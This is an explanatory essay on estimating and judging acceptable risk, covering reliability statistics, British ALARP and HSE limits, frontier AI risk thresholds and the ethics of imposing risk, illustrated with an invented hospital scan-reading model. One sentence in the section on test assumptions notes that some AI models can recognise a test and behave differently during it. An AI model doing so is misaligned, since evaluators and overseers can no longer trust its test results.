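A hospital that uses a system wants to know how likely it is to fail the next time it matters. That probability depends on the claimed rate and also on the chance that the claim is wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how much the doubt can matter. Suppose an expert is 95% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 10,000 demands and can say nothing about the remaining 5%. In the worst case, the system fails exactly once in 10,000 demands if the claim is true, and every time if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then

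0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

If an expert claims that a probability is at most *y*, with doubt *x* about that claim, the expert can only be sure that the probability is no higher than *x* + *y* − *xy*. With 5% doubt, even a claimed limit of one in a billion leaves this bound just above 5%.

Engineers who need to show a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 sometimes argue for 1 in 10,000 to leave a margin for doubt. By this formula, they would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. If the requirement were 1 in 100,000, they would need more than 99.999% confidence in a stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would claim that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them.

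The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it allows for a system that fails every time, which people would usually notice. If the expert could show that the claim is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the overall probability would fall to about 6 in 10,000, but Bloomfield and colleagues call such limits harder to defend.

Doubt also raises the probability of failure under milder assumptions. A failure rate can't go below zero but can be many times higher than expected, so the average of the plausible rates tends to exceed the most likely one. In one of their examples, the most likely rate is 3 in 1,000 and the expert is 67% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100, but the average is about 1 in 100. They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands, yet their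 judgements implied an overall failure probability of about 1 in 100.

The worst case is a poor guide to ordinary sampling error in the hospital's test, because 15 misses in 3,000 almost rule out a true rate above 1 in 100, though they leave plenty of doubt about whether it is below 1 in 200. A mistake in the test itself could conceal a much higher rate. For example, if an older version of the model had supplied the "right" answers, nobody would have counted the urgent findings that both versions miss.

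### An argument that may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a similar point about catastrophes so rare that experts have to calculate their probability instead of counting cases. Such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the probability that people actually care about is

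P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability at 1 in a million, readers are 99% confident that its argument is sound, and they would put the probability at 1 in 1,000 if it were not. The first term is then 0.99 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Changing one input at a time shows what matters:

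| Change to the example | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| None | About 11 in a million |
| The report's figure is 1 in a billion | About 10 in a million |
| Readers are 99.9% confident in the argument | About 2 in a million |
| The probability is 1 in 10 if the argument is unsound | About 1,000 in a million |

Checking the argument helps much more than making the calculation more impressive, which has little effect. As the last row shows, the result depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. This is a weakness of the formula because, as Ord and colleagues admit, that probability is usually the hardest number to estimate. Setting it to 1 gives the worst-case bound of Bloomfield and colleagues.

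Retractions of published papers give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They divide a sound argument into an adequate theory, an adequate model of the case at hand and correct calculations. Readers who are 99% confident in each part, given that the earlier parts are sound, should be only about 97% confident in the whole argument. Calculations alone go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, and one sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of its statistical results.

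A flawed argument may be as likely to overstate a moderate risk as to understate it. But when a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, a flaw more likely means the risk was understated, because almost any other estimate would be higher. Although any argument might be flawed, a second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps because both are less likely to be wrong than one alone.

The problem is most obvious with extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the argument behind that figure is excellent, nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics, so the figure is a poor guide to how likely the disaster is.

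The same adjustment barely changes the hospital's estimated miss rate. If there were a 1% chance that the vendor's test was unsound, and the model would then miss 1 in 20, the overall miss rate would rise from 0.5% to about 0.55%, or one more missed patient every two years. Doubt about the argument matters most when the claimed risk is tiny and the harm is enormous, as some of the most serious risks from AI are usually described.

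### What the calculations assume

All the above calculations from test results assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that the test resembles actual use.

Suppose the 3,000 scans came from only 1,000 patients, with three scans each, and the model always got all three right or all three wrong. The 15 misses would then represent five patients, and the interval would widen from 0.28%–0.82% to 0.16%–1.16%. Dependence matters more when a hospital relies on two safeguards. Suppose the model misses 1 urgent finding in 200 and a radiologist misses 1 in 50. Both would miss only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but a faint collapsed lung is hard for both to detect, so they may miss the same ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. The programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs,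 so using several of them helps much less than it would if their failures were independent.

A test result also applies only to the version that the vendor tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without trouble. If the vendor retrained its model on the 15 missed scans and then ran the same test again, it might report no misses in 3,000 and claim a limit of 1 in 1,000. The test would not support that claim, because the model had been trained on some of the test scans. Waymo's total probably also combines results from different versions, since the company seems likely to have changed its software many times along the way.

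A test of any size can mislead if its conditions differ from those in which the model is used. For example, the model might miss 1 in 200 urgent findings on new scanners and 1 in 50 on old ones. If the vendor tested it only on new scanners and half of the hospital's scanners are old, the hospital's true miss rate would be 1 in 80, well outside the interval. A test ten times larger, still only on new scanners, would make people more confident in the 1 in 200 figure, which is wrong for this hospital.

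Driverless cars show how much safety results can depend on the setting. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Some AI models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

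### Modelling harms that have not happened

Many of the harms feared from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone cause a catastrophe, cannot be counted over a series of trials, so researchers who want to quantify the risk have to combine estimates of its parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading proposals. The first, scenario-based risk estimation, lays out the steps by which a harm could occur and estimates its probability from them. The second sets thresholds for acceptable risk using a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors in which each factor's probability depends on the factors leading to it.

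Breaking a risk into steps lets researchers use evidence where they have it. They may be able to test whether a model can help with one stage of an attack, even if nobody can test the whole attack. But errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If a scenario has four steps and each is estimated to have a 1 in 10 chance, the estimate for the whole scenario is 1 in 10,000. If the true chance at each step is 1 in 5, the true chance of the whole is 1 in 625, which is 16 times higher. The scenario may also leave out an easier route to the same harm. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar weakness in models that calculate a program's reliability from its parts, because such models typically assume that the parts interact as the designer planned.

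Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts and still list model structure, scope, the use of evidence and validation as open questions. They argue that progress will require independent evaluation and institutions that keep the models up to date. For now, a numerical estimate of a catastrophic AI risk deserves the kind of doubt that Ord and colleagues describe. Researchers can still use it to find the step it depends on most and decide what to test next.

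The hospital's board has to decide which miss rate is low enough, and how confident it should be before it switches the model on, because none of these methods can determine either. The 95% in the rule of three is only a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, and that 99% is also common. To support a limit of 1 in 200, the vendor would need 139 urgent scans without a miss at 50% confidence and 919 at 99%.

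## Standards for judging a remaining risk acceptable

The first hospital's board knows how often the model misses an urgent finding, but it still has to convert that rate into a risk to patients. Suppose that one scanned patient in 50 has an urgent finding, that the model misses 1 in 200 of these, and that 1 miss in 10 is fatal. These are invented figures, like all the others for this hospital. A patient who has one scan a year then faces a yearly risk of dying from a missed finding of

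1/50 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

A hospital with 1,000 urgent patients a year scans 50,000 people in all, so it should expect one such death every two years. The vendor's test supports the miss rate fairly well. Even if the miss rate were 1 in 130, the upper limit at 95% confidence, the yearly risk would be 1 in 65,000. If the board also trusts the other two figures, it only has to decide whether the risk is low enough. The answer depends on which of several standards it uses.

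### A fixed limit

The simplest standard is a number that no risk may exceed. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published one for nuclear power stations in 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends it to other hazards and sorts yearly risks of death into three bands:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Band | What follows |
|---|---|---|
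| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity must stop or become safer, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The activity may go on if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Regulators usually ask for nothing more, but easy precautions remain a duty |

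The upper limit protects individuals from bearing too much risk, however much everyone else gains from the activity. HSE considered a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 just tolerable for a large group of workers over much of their working lives, and set the limit ten times lower for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year, which is hardly noticeable beside a person's yearly risk of death from all causes, about 1 in 100 when averaged over a lifetime.

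ISO and IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but HSE does not. HSE calls a risk tolerable when people are willing to live with it for some benefit, even if they are not happy about it, provided that someone is controlling it properly.

The hospital's risk of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the public limit, so the model passes. The board is borrowing a rule made for industrial hazards, but no obvious medical equivalent is as explicit. However, the result depends on whose risk the board calculates. Patients who arrive struggling to breathe face a risk of 1 in 8,000 if one in four of them has an urgent finding, and that is over the limit.

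A limit also has to be stricter when it covers a narrower category of risk. A patient exposed to ten AI tools, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000, faces a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, although each tool easily meets the limit by itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American rocket launches. Regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

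HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, far below the limit for workers. A risk can also warrant action even when it is low. Gas accidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is within the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

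### As low as reasonably practicable

Most risks in the British system fall in the middle band, where the rule is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The rule goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court held that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

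The burden of proof is therefore on whoever creates the risk. As extreme examples, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Inspectors seldom need to calculate, because they can usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. A new technology may have no such practice, in which case the employer has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores whether a company can afford a measure, so lack of money is no excuse for omitting it.

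The obvious further precaution at the hospital is a second reader, a radiologist who looks at every scan the model has cleared. Suppose she would catch only half of the model's misses, because many scans are hard for both. Across this hospital and another of the same size, which together see 100,000 patients a year, the model working alone leads to one death a year. The second reader would prevent half a death a year for £200,000, or £400,000 per death prevented.

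To decide whether that is too much, the board needs a value for preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, and the British figure had reached £1.83 million by 2016. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that anyone's life has that price. The second reader reduces each patient's risk by half that much, which is worth £5 at the 2001 value. She costs £2 per patient, less than the benefit, so ALARP requires the hospital to employ her, and the model working alone fails the standard.

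At a higher price, the board would have to decide when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for this. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

### Weighing costs against benefits

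Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has no such bias towards safety. A precaution is worth taking if its benefits exceed its costs, and otherwise the money should go elsewhere. At £2 per patient, this test favours the second reader as well. But £2 buys very little of a radiologist's time, and the two standards diverge as the price rises. With the value of preventing a death rounded up to £2 million:

| Cost of the second reader | Cost per death prevented | Cost-benefit analysis | ALARP, with a factor of 2 |
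|---|---|---|---|
| £2 per patient | £400,000 | Employ her | Employ her |
| £15 per patient | £3 million | Do without | Employ her |
| £25 per patient | £5 million | Do without | Do without |

With the factor of 10 for high public risks, ALARP would require her even at £25. The board would therefore have to decide whether 1 in 100,000 is a low or high risk, and the rule of thumb doesn't include a threshold between the two.

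The value of preventing a death is disputed. The 2016 figure came from a survey of 167 people conducted about 20 years earlier. A later review argued that it should be roughly ten times higher, a value that would justify the second reader at any price in the table. Health services, however, often use lower values. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) explains that they count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs (one QALY is a year in perfect health or two years at half quality). NICE generally pays £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, while the health department uses £70,000 when it appraises policies.

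At NICE's values, £400,000 should buy between 13 and 20 QALYs. Saving a 30-year-old with a collapsed lung would easily gain that many, but saving a frail 85-year-old would not. If most of the patients who die from missed findings are very old, NICE's values would count against paying for a second reader, even though ALARP requires one, because the same money could do more good for other patients. Critics reply that QALYs undervalue treatment for older and disabled people, who may never return to perfect health.

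Cost-benefit analysis is attractive because a hospital with a limited budget can't take every precaution. Its main fault, as HSE points out, is that a pure cost-benefit test sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. If the benefits to everybody else were large enough, it could justify exposing a few people to almost any risk.

### Comparison with the doctor

Suppose the hospital's radiologists miss 1 urgent finding in 100 when they read scans without the model. Their misses would kill two patients in 100,000 a year, while the model's kill one. A board that compares the model with the doctors it replaces would approve it, with good reason, because refusing it would leave patients with twice the risk. American nuclear regulators reasoned similarly when they compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, then the main alternative.

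But the verdict depends on which alternative the board compares the model with. The model does better than the doctors, and the model with a second reader does better still, so a board that only compares the model with the doctors will miss the safest option. The average doctor may also be the wrong comparison. If no radiologist works at night, a scan taken at 3 a.m. would otherwise go unread until morning, and even a much worse model might help. During the day, the alternative might be a chest specialist who misses very little.

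The people harmed can also change even when the total number harmed stays the same or falls. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 patients have urgent findings, and doctors would miss 20 of these while the model would miss 10. If none of the 10 are among the 20, using the model spares 20 patients a missed finding but harms 10 others whose findings doctors would have caught. Whether this is fair to those 10 is a separate question from whether the total has fallen.

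So the model passes two standards and fails a third:

| Standard | Comparison | The model working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit for the public | 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Comparison with doctors | 1 miss in 200 against 1 in 100 | Passes |
| ALARP | £400,000 per death prevented against at least £1 million | Fails until the hospital adds a second reader |

At this price, cost-benefit analysis gives the same result as ALARP, though the model would pass if the doctors were the only alternative and it cost no more than they do. EU medical device law is worded differently and requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

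### Learning from the risks people already take

Each of these standards contains a number that somebody had to choose. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed deriving such numbers from people's behaviour. He reasoned that society had adjusted to driving, flying and electricity over decades, so the balance it had reached between their risks and benefits showed roughly what it found acceptable. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimates of benefit. His two main conclusions were that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with similar benefits, and that the risk they accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

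Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in 1978 by directly asking 76 people in Oregon to rate the benefits, current risks and acceptable level of risk of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that many current risks were too high, and saw little connection between how beneficial an activity was and how risky it was. This is a problem for Starr, because if people regard the risks around them as too high, those risks can't reveal what they find acceptable.

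The survey supported part of Starr's view. People would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, and they wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks. But they also wanted stricter standards for risks that were unfamiliar or beyond their control. When other researchers repeated the study nearly 40 years later with a diverse group of US residents, the ranking of risks had barely changed, and dread influenced people's judgements even more. Critics who reanalysed Starr's numbers found that his formulas depended too heavily on his assumptions and his handling of the data.

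HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and recommends surveys only where there is no robust evidence from behaviour. Yet the British values for preventing a death and for a QALY come from surveys, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee. Neither method settles what is acceptable, because both measure what people accept or say they would accept.

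Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in several industries and found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, possibly because regulators often copy one another. Limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Even allowing for the different hazards, a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain by differences in what people value.

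### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. For example, a model must not raise the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack by more than a stated amount. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards, such as being able to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon.

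Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, because they can test what a model can do. But the harm from a model also depends on how many people would misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Without estimates of these factors, nobody can tell whether a capability threshold keeps the risk low, or whether the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons are equally strict.

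Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deriving one from the other. An invented example shows the steps:

1. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
2. Analysts map the ways in which such an attack could happen, and estimate that ten groups a year would attempt one with the model's help.
3. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in a million.
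4. The developer works out which abilities would give more help than that, and adds safeguards before a model acquires them.

No test can detect an increase of 1 in a million, so the fourth step depends on expert judgement. The calculation is still useful because it makes its assumptions explicit. If analysts expected 100 groups instead of 10, for example, the permitted help would fall to a tenth. A critic could challenge the estimated number of groups directly.

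The example counts only the risk that the model adds. Koessler and colleagues prefer this approach for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, provided developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But somebody must choose the baseline, which is the same problem the hospital has with its doctors. If every company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each can argue that its own model adds little risk, even as the total keeps growing.

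Later proposals have borrowed more from older industries. In 2025, Campos and colleagues proposed a framework for managing AI risk that adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. One of the approaches that Jackson and colleagues compare would set numerical thresholds with a Bayesian network. None of these proposals has produced an agreed limit. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus in the field. They warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria before it analyses the risk.

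### When the harm could be catastrophic

Limits on individual risk are inadequate when one event could kill a large share of humanity. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk would also be 1 in a million, the boundary of HSE's broadly acceptable band. But the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year, and few people would call that yearly chance of human extinction broadly acceptable.

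HSE has a separate criterion for accidents with many victims. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. If the permitted probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths and about 1 in 800 billion for 8 billion. HSE intended the criterion only for major industrial installations, and the limit for 8 billion deaths is useless because nobody could show that an AI system meets it. The chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater than the limit itself.

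ALARP runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose a safeguard would remove the danger completely, and a prevented death is worth £2 million. What a developer would have to spend depends almost entirely on the probability:

| Yearly chance of killing 8 billion people | Expected deaths a year | Yearly benefit of the safeguard | Spending required with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | £16 billion | Up to £160 billion |
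| 1 in a billion | 8 | £16 million | Up to £160 million |

No available evidence could distinguish these two probabilities, yet the first might require a company to spend more than it has, while a large company could afford what the second requires. The £2 million figure is also doubtful here because it values small changes in risk, as HM Treasury notes, and what people would pay to be slightly safer is a poor guide to the value of preventing everyone's death.

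Including the benefits of AI doesn't fix the calculation. A system expected to save 10,000 lives a year through medical research would pass an expected-value test if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, but fail if it were 1 in 500,000. Counting the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out could make the loss many times larger, and how much they should count is controversial.

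One response is to abandon the calculation and rule out certain outcomes altogether. HSE holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would forbid any activity with even a remote chance of catastrophe, so the rule needs a minimum probability below which people may ignore the danger, and that number is also open to dispute. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) raises the opposite worry in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asking whether officials overreact to unlikely but striking disasters and neglect ordinary risks, such as driving and smoking, that kill far more people. The question is fair for chemical accidents, which have a long record, but it has less force for a danger that could happen only once, because the absence of past victims would be no evidence that the danger is small.

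### The case for and against fixed numbers

The best argument for a numerical limit is that it commits people in advance. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable once the estimate arrives, and a limit it has already published makes this harder. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets developers put their effort where it reduces risk most. A limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule prescribing particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

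The main argument against strict limits on estimated risk is that nobody can yet estimate most of these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and knowledge is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. When risk is hard to estimate, a strict limit also encourages developers to manipulate the estimates to meet it, and the resulting figure will look more scientific than admitting that the risk is unknown. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that separate assessors judge each step towards a harm without estimating the total. This would make it harder to aim for a convenient answer, though errors in the steps would still multiply.

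A limit can also weaken the motive to reduce risk further. A fixed limit alone gives the hospital no reason to employ the second reader, because its risk is already a tenth of the limit. For this reason, the British system combines the limit with ALARP, and HSE calls its numbers guidelines to interpret with common sense, not rigid benchmarks.

For frontier AI, Koessler and colleagues propose a similar compromise, in which risk thresholds inform decisions but don't determine them until risk estimates improve. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could veto the release. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes the number down, though some people think it is too early to choose numbers because that would require settling so much about the value of lives,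 future generations and caution. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds now, but they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

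## Who may accept a risk on behalf of others

The yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 that the first hospital's board weighed is an average over 50,000 patients. Suppose that all of the model's misses fall on 5% of them, people with severely curved spines, whose lungs look unusual on a scan. These 2,500 patients then bear the whole expected toll of half a death a year, and each of them faces a yearly risk of

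0.5/2,500 = 1/5,000.

That is twice the British limit for the public, although the average risk is a tenth of the limit. The other 47,500 patients bear no risk from the model.

The vendor's test might already contain the evidence. If 5% of its 3,000 urgent scans came from people with curved spines, the model missed 15 of 150 scans in that group and none of the other 2,850. Even with so few scans, the 95% interval for the group runs from about 6% to 16%, far above 1 in 200. But a board cannot see this if it sees only the total of 15 misses in 3,000 scans.

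Suppose also that the radiologists' miss rate of 1 in 100 is the same in every group. Replacing them with the model still halves the expected deaths, but it raises the yearly risk for patients with curved spines from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000.

A radiologist could read those 2,500 scans at £2 each, which would cost £5,000 and avert 0.45 deaths a year, or about £11,000 per death prevented. The hospital would have to do this under both cost-benefit analysis and ALARP. But if the software could not sort scans by patient, the hospital would have to use the model for everyone or for no one. The board would then be deciding whether to make 2,500 people less safe so that 47,500 could be safer, and it is not obvious that the board is entitled to make that choice for them.

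### Accepted and acceptable

A vote among the patients would not help those with curved spines. The other 95% would be safer with the model, so if everyone voted in their own interest, a large majority would choose it.

Such a result would show that the patients accept the model, but not that its risk is acceptable. Taebi (2016) explains this distinction in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*.

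Taebi cites a company that asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" that was actually a uranium enrichment plant. The company neither estimated nor explained the radiological risks, and it consulted communities some distance from the proposed sites instead of those right beside them. The nominations therefore came from people who lacked the relevant information and would not have borne most of the risk.

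Full information would not remove every problem. Several European countries have considered burying their nuclear waste in a shared repository. This could benefit future generations, because the countries could choose the safest rock and there would be fewer sites that somebody could dig into by mistake. But a poor country might volunteer to host the repository because it needs the money, and waste would then tend to move from richer countries to poorer ones with the agreement of both. Taebi accepts that compensation can be a fair return for bearing a burden, but warns that it can also work as a bribe. The people who will live near the repository in 500 years also cannot consent to the risk.

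People may reject an acceptable risk. A town might reject a technology because of a false rumour, even though its risks are small and fairly shared. Still, Taebi objects to treating public opposition as a marketing problem, since people sometimes oppose a project for reasons planners have overlooked, such as a local community bearing the risks while a whole region benefits.

For this reason Taebi wants ethical analysis to include the opinions of the people affected. They have a moral right to be informed about risks and to consent to them, they hold diverse values that a democracy should respect, and they know things about their own situation that experts don't. He proposes combining their opinions with ethical theory through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and moral theories,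 and revise all three until they fit together. Taebi admits that people may never fully agree, but thinks the process would at least expose the reasons for their disagreement.

Taebi also suggests asking everyone to answer as if the repository were going to be in their own community. The hospital could similarly ask every patient to judge the model as if she had a curved spine. This would correct the bias of the vote, but it may overcorrect, because people who imagine themselves in the worst position have no reason to care how many others the model would save. Taebi expects the answers to be very cautious.

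### Reasons owed to each person

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) holds that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Other considerations can override this right, in his view, but it is difficult to say when they do.

Standard risk analysis would override this right whenever total benefits outweigh total risks. Hansson objects that this lets one person's benefit cancel out another's danger. For example, a factory may enrich a country but pollute one neighbourhood, whose residents bear all the health risk and receive a small share of the money.

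Hansson illustrates the objection with a gas leak at a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The example shows that expected deaths leave something out, but not that they are unimportant, since many people would hesitate to accept about ten deaths to spare one man. If the repairman volunteered, most people would feel differently about sending him, although the expected deaths would be the same.

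Hansson holds that whoever imposes a risk must have sufficient reasons for exposing each particular person to it, in addition to showing that the risk is worth taking. If the model halves the number of deaths, that is a good reason to use it, but a patient with a curved spine could reply that it makes her ten times more likely to die of a missed finding.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turns this concern into a procedure. An analyst begins by identifying who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, bearing in mind that one person can have several of these roles. The next step is to look for ethically problematic combinations. At the hospital, the roles might look like this:

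| | Decides | Benefits | Bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Yes | Yes, because the hospital saves radiologists' time | Only if its members are patients too |
| The vendor | No, but it chooses which test results to publish | Yes | No |
| Most patients | No | Yes, because the model misses fewer findings | No |
| Patients with curved spines | No | Hardly | Yes |

The last row is the most troubling, because these patients bear the risk without benefiting much or having a say. One of the seven questions about the three roles in Hermansson and Hansson's *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007) is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. The board does, as does an AI company that decides whether to release its own model. Benefiting doesn't make the decision wrong, but it is a reason to have somebody else check it.

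### The veto problem

Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Smith's example is making toast, and Hansson's are driving a car through a town where other people live and heating a house with coal. If everyone has a right not to be put at risk, it may seem that everyone must consent to such risks. If each person could veto every one of them, the result would be "a society of stalemates", with hardly any technology.

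In the hospital example, a veto might not protect people from risk, because every option puts somebody at risk, including leaving the scans unread. Patients with curved spines would veto the model, and the other patients could veto the radiologists, who miss more of those patients' urgent findings than the model does.

Hansson considers two ways to weaken the requirement and rejects both. One is to let the right lapse when the probability of harm is small enough. But as the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out, under traditional theories of rights, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. These theories set no minimum harm, so they offer no basis for choosing a minimum probability. A regulator can still set a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the number has to come from elsewhere.

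The other is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position, and the answer depends on how they deal with uncertainty. Patients who assumed they had an equal chance of being any of the 50,000 would choose the model, because it lowers their risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. Patients who cared only about the worst position they might occupy would choose the radiologists, because the risk in that position is 1 in 50,000 with the radiologists and 1 in 5,000 with the model. Philosophers have argued about these two rules for decades, and Hansson sees no single rule that everyone would have to adopt.

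His own solution comes from revising a rule until it allows ordinary life without sacrificing anyone:

| People may expose someone to a risk only if | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit outweighs it, whoever receives the benefit | One person can suffer for the sake of others |
| a greater benefit to her outweighs it | It forbids driving, since most strangers' journeys are of no use to her |
| she benefits enough herself, or several people run the same risk under an arrangement that benefits her | It allows driving, but people can't exchange different kinds of risk |
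| the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society |
| that system is also equitable | Hansson's preliminary proposal |

People in a modern economy often exchange different risks. A person may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while people elsewhere live near a factory that makes something she uses. Under the final rule, she can't veto her local factory, but she can object if she always loses in such exchanges.

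The patient with a curved spine might therefore have to put up with the scan reader if the hospital also used a different tool that was especially good for patients like her, or spent the savings on seeing them sooner. The rule is a reasonable reply to the veto problem because it requires a fair overall arrangement instead of everyone's agreement to each risk. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on the word "equitable", which Hansson doesn't define. Nobody can audit all the risks that a society's members impose on each other, so a company could always claim that its victims are compensated somewhere else. The rule is easier to apply to a single hospital, where somebody could list the tools and work out which patients gain or lose from each.

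The hospital's obligations to its patients also depend on what it knows. If nobody could tell beforehand which 2,500 people the model would fail, every patient could reasonably treat her risk as 1 in 100,000, and the hospital could offer all of them the same justification. Once somebody discovers that the misses are linked to curved spines, that justification no longer works for patients with curved spines. A vendor can therefore make a risk look easier to justify than it is by avoiding breaking down its results by group.

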